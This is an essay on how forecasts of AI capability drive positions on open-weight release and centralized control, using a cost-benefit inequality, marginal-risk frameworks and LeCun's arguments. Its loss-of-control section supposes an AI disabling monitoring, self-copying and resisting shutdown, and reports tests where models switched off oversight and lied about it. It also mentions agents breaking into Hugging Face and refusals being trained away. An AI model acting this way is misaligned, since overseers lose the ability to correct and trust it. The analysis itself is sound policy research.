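# How Beliefs About the Limits of AI Capability Shape Views on Open Release and Central Control

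## What is disputed, and what a capability ceiling is

A company that has built a large AI model can publish it for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. Researchers, companies and governments have argued over that choice since at least 2019, when OpenAI at first held back its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A related dispute is whether many competing companies, a few, or perhaps a single government project should control the most capable models. People who disagree on both questions often share the goals of spreading AI's benefits widely and avoiding catastrophe. But they differ greatly in what they expect AI to be able to do, and one explanation of the dispute is that these expectations drive their positions.

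### Weights, and what a person can do with them

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers to questions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the whole model without having paid to train it.

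An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and offers the model only through an app or online interface, where it can monitor use and cut off access. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term properly also covers the training data and code, which most developers who publish weights keep private.

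*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to a few practical differences. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Programmers can compress the model to fit cheaper hardware. They can also *fine-tune* it, or train it further on examples they choose, perhaps to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but only by the methods they choose to offer.

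Someone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and further training can undo those refusals. The developer will not find out, because the model is running on a machine the developer cannot see. With a closed model, the developer can read the traffic, notice signs of abuse and close the account. The difference is a little smaller in practice, because a model with trillions of weights needs expensive machines and people who know how to run them. Some users therefore go through a commercial host, which knows which models it is running and could help the developer watch for abuse.

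Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. In early 2023, Meta tried to limit who could have its first LLaMA model, but the weights spread anyway. Flaws are harder to fix for the same reason. A developer can fix a closed model for every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Licences are a weak substitute for being able to recall the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

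### Degrees of openness

There are several levels of access between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one whose components are all public. The levels below follow Bengio and colleagues. The example in the last row comes from *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
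| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through the interface | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model, run it and modify it | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study the training as well, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
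| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

Every row above the open-weight row counts as a closed model. The dispute is over moving from closed to open weights, because the developer then permanently gives up control of the model.

Licences add distinctions that the table leaves out. DeepSeek's terms let anyone use, change and sell its models, while Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 once they pass a $20 million threshold. Courts have hardly tested such conditions. Developers can also vary who gets a model, and when. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the company gave it only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 weaknesses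 in critical software. *Restriction* means any rule or choice that keeps a model's weights from general release, ranging from staged access like this to a legal ban.

### Releasing a model and controlling the frontier

Whether a developer should release a given model is one question. How many actors should control the strongest models is another, and *centralization* means the degree to which building and controlling them rests with few companies, governments or projects. Public argument tends to run the two together. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in August 2026 that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and offered American open-weight models as the remedy, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). The models that Meta launched the same day were small enough to run on a laptop. Whatever their merits, models of that size do little to change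 who controls the *frontier models*, those among the most capable in existence at a given time. (Meta also promised the weights of another model, Muse Spark 1.2.)

How openly AI models are released is a separate question from how centrally their development is controlled. Ten rival laboratories that all kept their weights private would make a closed but fairly decentralized industry. A single state project that published each model after two years would be open, in a sense, but extremely centralized. The policy tools also differ. A ban on open-weight models affects release, while export controls on chips and licences to build powerful models affect who can compete at all.

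People do have a reason for treating the questions as one, since all these measures limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) groups them under *nonproliferation* for this reason. But publishing a frontier model's weights gives many more people that model, not the data centres they would need to train its successor. A judgement about release therefore depends mainly on what one existing model can do, including after strangers have modified it, while a judgement about centralization depends on models that nobody has built yet.

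### Three kinds of ceiling

A *capability ceiling* is the highest level of ability, or of effect on the world, that a person expects AI to reach in the period that matters to a decision. People who speak of the limits of AI may mean any of three limits, and they often do not say which.

One kind of capability ceiling is a technical limit on what models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI systems will never develop the abilities they would need to escape human control. Technical limits can also be narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance plays such a large part in these matters that skilled humans already perform close to the best anyone could. An advantage of such a prediction is that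 a model might one day disprove it in a fair contest.

A person can believe that AI capability has no technical limit and still expect its real-world effects to be limited. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly hold this view. They accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can keep capability from turning into power. They also expect the economic effects to come slowly, because someone has to turn a capable model into products, and firms, regulators and workers then have to change how they operate. Their main precedent is electric power. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity figures, and they arrived only when owners had redesigned their factories around the new technology. Self-driving cars took over two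 decades because developers could not safely gather experience on real roads any faster. This reasoning applies better to hospitals and factories than to criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned workplace.

The remaining kind is a limit within a given period. Someone who is sure that *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, will arrive eventually may still plan for much less if a decision covers only five years. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would make any list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor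 say they do not know what follows the world of advanced AI they describe, so part of the dispute is about timing.

Dates are awkward to apply to the release of a model, because nobody can reverse it and the model stays in circulation after the five years are over. If progress continues, the model's own abilities will look modest by then, but other people will have had all that time to build on it.

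### Misuse and loss of control

A capability ceiling matters to policy because of the harm that could occur below it, and the debate is mostly about two kinds of harm. *Misuse* is deliberate harm by people using AI. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave an open-weight model the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the underlying flaws and produced an attack that could steal saved passwords from anyone who merely opened a web page. This was an experiment, but a thief who did the same would be misusing the model by using its skill to cause harm intentionally.

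*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. It can happen without anyone wanting it. For example, a company might give an AI system a goal and wide access to its computers. The system might then disable monitoring that gets in its way, copy itself to machines elsewhere, and keep running after the engineers try to shut it down. Nothing like this has happened on a scale that people could not recover from. But in laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

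Bengio and colleagues attribute experts' disagreement about loss of control to differing views of what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Only the first concerns a capability ceiling. Someone may expect extremely capable systems but little danger, because they think the systems will behave well or be closely watched, so a forecast of risk always involves more than a forecast of ability.

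### The claim and its rivals

The disputed claim is that people's positions on openness and centralization follow more from their forecasts of risk than from their values. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if AI may become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to concentrate control, because governments can monitor a handful of developers. If AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, the main dangers come from people using it for their own ends. Concentrated power is then one of those dangers, and wide availability is part of the defence. They doubt that a compromise would work, because each defence worsens the problem the other is meant to address.

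People's views on open release and central control may come from their values rather than their beliefs about AI's limits. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. Lambert traces a similar conviction to the free software movement of the 1980s, which held that users should control their own computing regardless of the practical results. Someone who believes this can favor open release without predicting how capable AI will become. But the California case is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, since those scholars considered the restrictions illegitimate partly because they did not believe the predictions behind them.

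The other rival explanation is commercial interest. Lambert says one motive for open release is that large companies want to lower the price of whatever their customers need alongside the main product. A chip maker gains if models are free, and Nvidia was among the more than twenty companies that urged American policymakers in July 2026 to protect open-weight models. Those who warn about open models can also be suspected of commercial motives. Fasano and colleagues published their warning about a Chinese open-weight model through Anthropic, which sells closed models.

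If people's views on open release and central control depend on their forecasts of AI capability, those views should change when the forecasts do. If they depend on values, they should stay the same even when forecasts change. If they depend on commercial interest, a company's view should follow what it sells. Interests may also influence forecasts, since an executive who sells closed models has a reason to find open ones frightening. Public statements alone will rarely show whether the forecast or the interest came first.

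Closed models lead open-weight ones in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on 3 December, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, about six. The closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Chinese companies made every 2026 open-weight model in Lambert's October timeline of important releases.

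## How a forecast of capability becomes a decision about release

Suppose a company has just trained a frontier model and must decide whether to publish the weights. Publishing is the better choice when

B + K > p × L

B is the benefit of open access, meaning whatever people gain from holding the weights that they would not get through the company's own interface. K is the harm that release avoids by spreading control, for example by preventing a sole supplier from dictating what everyone else may do with AI. L is the size of a severe harm, such as an epidemic that someone started with the model's help, and p is how far release raises the probability of that harm. Multiplying p by L gives the expected harm, which is the average loss if the company could take the same gamble many times. (Everyday harms such as scams can come off B.)

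Dividing by L gives a threshold, p* = (B + K) / L. People have reason to favour release if they put p below this threshold, and restriction if they put it above.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured these quantities for any model, so the numbers here are illustrative. If B is 10, K is 5 and L is 10,000, a severe harm is a thousand times as bad as open access is good, and the threshold is 15 / 10,000, or 0.15%.

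Suppose two people disagree only about how capable AI will become. One expects it to stay fairly limited and puts p at 0.01%, while the other expects far more capable systems and puts p at 1%. For the first person, the expected harm is 1, so release has a net benefit of 14. For the second, the expected harm is 100, so release has a net loss of 85. If both came to care three times as much about concentrated power, K would rise to 15 and the threshold would move to 0.25%. Neither of them would change sides, but someone who puts p at 0.2% would switch to favoring release.

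| Estimate of p | Expected harm | Net value of release if K = 5 | Net value of release if K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | +14 | +24 |
| 0.2% | 20 | −5 | +5 |
| 1% | 100 | −85 | −75 |

Values decide the matter only for people whose estimates lie near the threshold. Whether forecasts drive the dispute therefore depends on how widely people's estimates vary compared with their values. If estimates of p differ a hundredfold while views of B and K differ threefold, forecasts will explain most of the disagreement. Values will explain most of it if most people's estimates are close to the threshold.

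K also depends on factual beliefs as well as values. For example, K is 5 if release lowers the probability of some equally severe abuse of power by 0.05 percentage points. A person might triple K because they value liberty more, or because they think such abuse is three times as likely.

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If L rises to 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.0015%, and even the person at 0.01% restricts. People who expect superintelligence often count human extinction among the possible harms, which makes it hard to give L any number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe enough to use, points out that with even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. An infinite L makes the threshold zero, so no benefit could justify release. But the same reasoning can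 count against restriction, which might also carry some tiny chance of a permanent catastrophe, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove. With infinities on both sides, the inequality gives no answer. To use it, people have to choose a very large but finite L and compare probabilities.

Some specialists would not use the inequality to make the release decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. That is a fair objection to publishing a model's weights on the basis of an estimate that p is 0.14%. The inequality is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about.

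### How a capability ceiling enters p

For misuse, p is the product of four probabilities:

p = (the model reaches the dangerous capability) × (someone turns it to harm) × (defences fail) × (the harm was not available anyway)

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. If the four are 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%, p is 0.1%, which is below the threshold of 0.15% and so favours release. Someone who is certain that the model has the capability but accepts the other three figures gets 0.2% and favours restriction. If that person also thinks defences will fail only one time in twenty, p drops back to 0.1%. A low enough capability ceiling brings p to zero whatever the other probabilities are, but a high ceiling removes only one of the obstacles to a disaster.

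The multiplication also explains how reasonable people end up so far apart. Two people who differ by a little more than threefold on each of the four parts can differ a hundredfold on p. They could find each other's figure for every part acceptable and still end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

Open weights can be trained further, so the capability that matters is greater than what the published model shows. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should measure what a well-resourced group could make the model do with further training. The developer of a closed model can reasonably assess it with the safeguards in place. A level of ability that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be dangerous in an open one.

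Estimates of harmful use depend heavily on who the analyst assumes the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that evaluations routinely leave this unstated, and proposes that developers specify the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. A lone novice and a state weapons programme would give very different values of p for the same model. But an analyst can't treat the two separately because, as Tse and colleagues note, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the modified model, after which an ordinary user only has to download it.

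Splitting p this way works less well for loss of control. An analyst could replace "someone turns it to harm" with the chance that the system pursues harmful ends by itself, but p has to be the probability that *release* adds, and a closed model might escape control too. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Someone who fears loss of control most may have a stronger reason to oppose building the model than to oppose publishing it.

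When a developer withholds a model's weights, some groups can find a substitute sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. A well-funded attacker who cannot download the weights may steal them, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. A small hospital's security staff probably won't do any of these things. In the paper's illustrative baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and a defender takes about 1.43 years. The assumed chance of having found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by the average time. After a year of restriction, the attacker has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and the defender has a 50% chance. If the weights are equally useful to both, publishing them at the start adds more to the defender's expected capability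 than to the attacker's.

The result depends on whether defenders or attackers find substitutes faster. When Commey instead assumes that defenders take eight months on average and attackers five years, release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. A casual criminal who would never have found a substitute gains almost the whole capability from release, whichever of the other groups is faster.

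### Why a higher ceiling need not favour restriction

More capable AI raises p, and usually L as well. It can also raise B, because a better model does more good in more hands, and K, because sole control over it is worth more to anyone inclined to abuse that control. The person who puts p at 1% and expects a harm of 100 would favour release if K were 100 instead of 5, since B + K would then be 110, even though the forecast seemed to rule release out. People who expect very powerful AI disagree about how fast K grows. K stays small if publishing one model does little to spread control over its successors.

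Commey assigns closed access a penalty for rare but large losses, such as those from a break-in at the provider, political capture of the company, or a single failure that affects everyone who depends on it. Commey tested how much such assumptions matter by evaluating 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping the model permanently behind controlled access was best in 25.8% of the combinations where this penalty was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% where it was in the highest quarter. The assumed benefits of openness had a stronger effect, with the share falling from 31.5% to 6.5% as they rose.

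This is compatible with the worked example, even though tripling K moved neither person there. Commey varied the harm from casual misuse about fourteenfold, not a hundredfold, so many of the combinations resemble the middle row of the table. The percentages also depend on the ranges chosen. Narrower ranges for every input cut the overall share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%. These figures are shares of the combinations on a grid, so they don't measure how likely restriction is to be right.

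### The worth of waiting

So far each person has had a single estimate of p, but many people are unsure. Because nobody can take back published weights, being unsure is itself a reason to hold back. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is 0.505%, which makes the expected harm 50.5 and the value of releasing now −35.5. Never releasing is worth 0. Suppose the company can also learn which figure is right, through testing and delay that reduce the value of the outcome by 2. If p is low, it publishes and gains 14. If p is high, it keeps the weights private and gains nothing. The average gain is 7, or 5 after subtracting the loss from testing and delay.

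Economists call this *option value*. It exists because a company that keeps its weights private can still publish them next year, while one that publishes and then learns that p is 1% cannot withdraw them to avoid the loss of 85. If developers could recall weights, they could publish first and learn from experience.

The figure of 5 assumes a perfect test. If the test is wrong one time in ten in either direction, false alarms reduce the gain by 0.7 on average and missed dangers reduce it by 4.25. The gain, net of the 2 deducted for the test, is then only 0.05. Missed dangers also seem to be the error that current tests are least able to exclude. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, telling Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also notes that in the same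 month Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Developers sometimes delay releasing a model's weights so they can learn more about it first. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then gave wider access through an interface, and released the weights only when safety evaluations and preparations were complete. Tse and colleagues present this as good practice, though some of them work for Z.AI.

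Delay can be valuable even if nobody learns anything about p, provided that defenders use the time. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study a game in which an AI laboratory decides who gets a new model and when, and an attacker and a defender then race over flaws in software. The attacker has to find a flaw, write an attack and launch it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the new model at once, the attacker has fewer steps to complete. If neither gets it, nothing changes. The defender does best with a period of exclusive access, and in the game so does the laboratory, even after accounting for what it loses by delaying. Landolt and colleagues estimated the two sides' abilities by polling a panel of language models, so the evidence for their exact figures is thin. The mechanism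 is easier to believe, and they point out that Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

A head start has to be long enough for the work. In Commey's model, the chance that chosen defenders finish before an attacker finds a substitute, and before the public release, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is how many times a year the defenders could complete the job on average, λ is the corresponding rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If the defenders are slow (0.5) and the attackers quick (4), it works 11% of the time, and no extension could raise that above one in nine.

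Governments also face risks from waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A developer deciding about one model is in a better position because it can lift its own restriction at any time. Its main worry is that a rival will publish a similar model in the meantime, which would make most of the harms and benefits of release possible anyway.

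### Measuring marginal risk

The most influential attempt to make estimates of p more rigorous is the framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024. They ask analysts to estimate *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. An open-weight model that recites facts about a virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. The framework has six steps, which they tried out on two kinds of misuse.

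| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups and state-backed attackers | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and celebrities |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already use free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already produce such images |
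| Describe existing defences | Layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
| Judge how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can search with the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and AI does not greatly change the balance | Older models will stay in use whatever safeguards new ones have |
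| Conclusion in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. All seven named a threat, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk. One of the four, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023), had concluded that the risks of openness may come to outweigh its benefits for some highly capable models. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. However, it cannot show by itself that open models increased the risk. Seger and colleagues were also warning mostly about models that did not yet exist, for which no such evidence could be collected.

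By 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness in this way. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and that it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over.

How risky a release looks depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. gpt-oss seems to add very little compared with those models, but it adds a good deal compared with a world without AI, since the best models were within five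 points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers do not consistently say which comparison they are making. They warn that if everyone uses the newest models as the baseline, each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Developers have an incentive to choose a comparison that makes their models look less risky. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identified six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose safety policies took account of rivals' models. Some policies allowed a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a more hostile post from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that a developer can make any increase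 in risk look small by dividing it into smaller steps.

The release inequality helps show when small steps are a problem. Suppose developers publish ten models, each slightly better than the last, and each adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of a severe harm. The expected harm is 5 per release and 50 in all. The ten releases would be worth it if each brought the full benefit of 15, for a total of 150, but a slightly better model brings only slightly more benefit. If the tenth model adds a benefit of 2, it fails the test because its expected harm is 5. A developer will still publish it if they compare the model's risks with those of last month's models but its benefits with having no AI at all.

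One alternative is to cap total risk, as regulators do in older industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Airlines must meet that standard regardless of their competitors' safety records. Total risk is harder to estimate for AI, because aviation has long records of failure, whereas AI catastrophes are rare or hypothetical. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed standard could put developers who follow it at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

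Marginal risk is hardest to judge when capabilities jump. Analysts learn what existing models add by looking at what people have done with them, but a model with new capabilities has no such record. The software column of the table shows how quickly a judgement can become outdated. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. In the Firefox experiment of 2026, an open-weight model produced a working attack. That does not prove that the real-world risk had become high. But the 2024 conclusion depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and by 2026 that was much harder to take for granted.

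Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, and they wanted analysts to state their forecasts among the assumptions. Stating the forecast may be enough for a closed model, because the developer can repeat the analysis and tighten access if the forecast proves wrong. A developer who has released open weights can't tighten access later, so the original forecast has to hold for good. Two analysts could use the same evidence in all six steps of the framework and still disagree about release, because one expects steady progress and the other expects a jump.

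## Why people who expect limited AI favour open release

A person can estimate p to be low because they expect AI models to stay limited, or because they expect even very capable models to change the world slowly. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, makes the first argument, based on technical limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the second. In both cases, much of the support for open release comes from premises that have little to do with limits.

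### LeCun's argument up to 2024

LeCun's doubts are about *large language models*, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly by predicting text. In the 2023 TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. In January 2024 he told TIME that they could not really reason, plan anything unlike their training examples, or invent new things.

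LeCun supported this with a calculation about data. A large model of the time learned from about 10 trillion word fragments of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in more than 10¹⁵ bytes, over 50 times as much. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge is common sense about the physical world, and that a model cannot learn it from text because nobody writes it down. The interviewer objected that text records the whole history of human thought, while a child's eyes take in mostly shapes and movement. Even if LeCun is right about the data, his argument gives much less reason to expect weakness at mathematics or programming, which people do largely in writing, than at physical tasks.

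If a model can only repeat roughly what it read in public sources, releasing it openly adds almost no risk. LeCun cited a RAND Corporation study which, by his account, found that the models of the day did not make it easier to devise biological weapons. He had also pointed out in 2023 that open generative models had been available for several years without the mass disinformation or cyberattacks that people had predicted. The history of GPT-2 supports this point. According to the Chinese outlet 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), researchers at Cornell University rated the credibility of its output out of ten, giving 6.91 to the full model that OpenAI had held back and 6.72 to a version half its size.

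But LeCun's support for openness never depended only on a limit to AI capability. When TIME asked whether open release would still be appropriate as models approached human-level intelligence, he answered that "the first-order answer is yes". He expected nearly everyone to get their information from AI assistants one day, and thought that no single company should control them, just as no single company could have written Wikipedia. Influence on that scale would make K large in the release inequality, and K would grow as the assistants improved.

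LeCun had separate answers to the dangers of future systems, and neither requires AI to stay weak. On misuse, he argued that wide release speeds up progress for everyone, so that criminals always trail behind and people can set "my good AI against your bad AI". This assumes that a better model can be used to stop harm done with a worse one, which is more plausible for spam than for an epidemic. On loss of control, he argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, giving the example of orangutans, which are clever but solitary and do not seek to dominate others.

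He did recognise how much the forecast matters. He said in 2023 that weighing the risks against the benefits makes no sense for people who believe the risks are existential. He also traced his disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he shared the Turing Award, partly to Hinton's higher opinion of what language models can do.

### What LeCun says in 2026

LeCun's conclusion has not changed, but he now allows exceptions. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June, he agreed that language models were superhuman at translation and some coding but insisted that they offered no path to human-level intelligence. He also predicted that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" the following year, borrowing a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Park Ji-eun's Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026),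 he said in Seoul in October that AI only reproduces what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development. He added that progress comes gradually in many separate fields, so no AI could suddenly appear and take control.

LeCun's alternative is the *world model*, a system that learns from images, sound and sensors as well as text, and predicts the results of actions it could take. He founded AMI Labs to build world models. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small, well-trained model represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size.

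LeCun still wants open models to be shared infrastructure. In a keynote at the United Nations in June, he said that most countries cannot afford to build leading models alone but could build one together (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*). Under his Project Tapestry, each country or university would train on its own archives and share only the resulting weights, not the documents. A working consortium could also train a model's successors, which people cannot do with published weights alone.

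LeCun also opposes restrictions on closed models. In June the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, and LeCun, although he often attacks the company, compared the measure to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as quoted by Kitson (2026) in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. In November he accused Amodei of having exaggerated AI's dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic replies that it never sought a ban, according to Faisal (2026) in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

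In 2024 LeCun called the models too limited to be dangerous. After OpenAI's agents broke into the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, he instead blamed the people who had failed to contain them. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents in which agents act without permission were "totally preventable", because the agents had done what people asked and the engineers had not contained them securely. This argument is less reassuring about open weights, since whoever downloads a model decides whether to contain it.

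### Technical limits that models have passed

LeCun's 2024 statement that language models cannot invent new things is no longer true of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the main results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds of further results followed in October. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

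The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could cause human extinction, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

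Sceptics dispute what the proof means. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and infers that general intelligence has not arrived. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof nobody can follow gives people no understanding. These are reasonable points about intelligence and mathematics, but they matter less when deciding whether to release a model. An attacker needs only an attack that works, even if they don't understand it and had to help the model find it. The need for expert guidance does, however, reduce the number of people who could do something comparable.

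LeCun's exception for software matters more to the release debate than his exception for mathematics. The open-weight model in the Firefox experiment produced an attack that nobody could have looked up. The claim that a model only repeats public knowledge is therefore wrong for cyberattacks, even on LeCun's own account of what AI can do. The claim is more plausible for biological weapons, because laboratory skill is largely unwritten knowledge of the kind he says text lacks. But even in that area, the best models of 2025 came close to OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

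None of this refutes LeCun's central claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. But the claim has become less useful for deciding what to release, because a model can be dangerous at one task while remaining worse than a toddler at others. The claim also applies only to language models, not to AI in general. Kitson describes AMI Labs as an open-source company, so if its world models succeed, LeCun will be arguing for the open release of systems designed to overcome the limits he has described. He will then have to rely entirely on his arguments about defence, control and the diversity of information.

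### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. In their view, humans lose control of AI if capable systems first gain power over the world and then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step cannot be stopped, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent that step by auditing systems, limiting what each can access, and installing automatic shut-offs.

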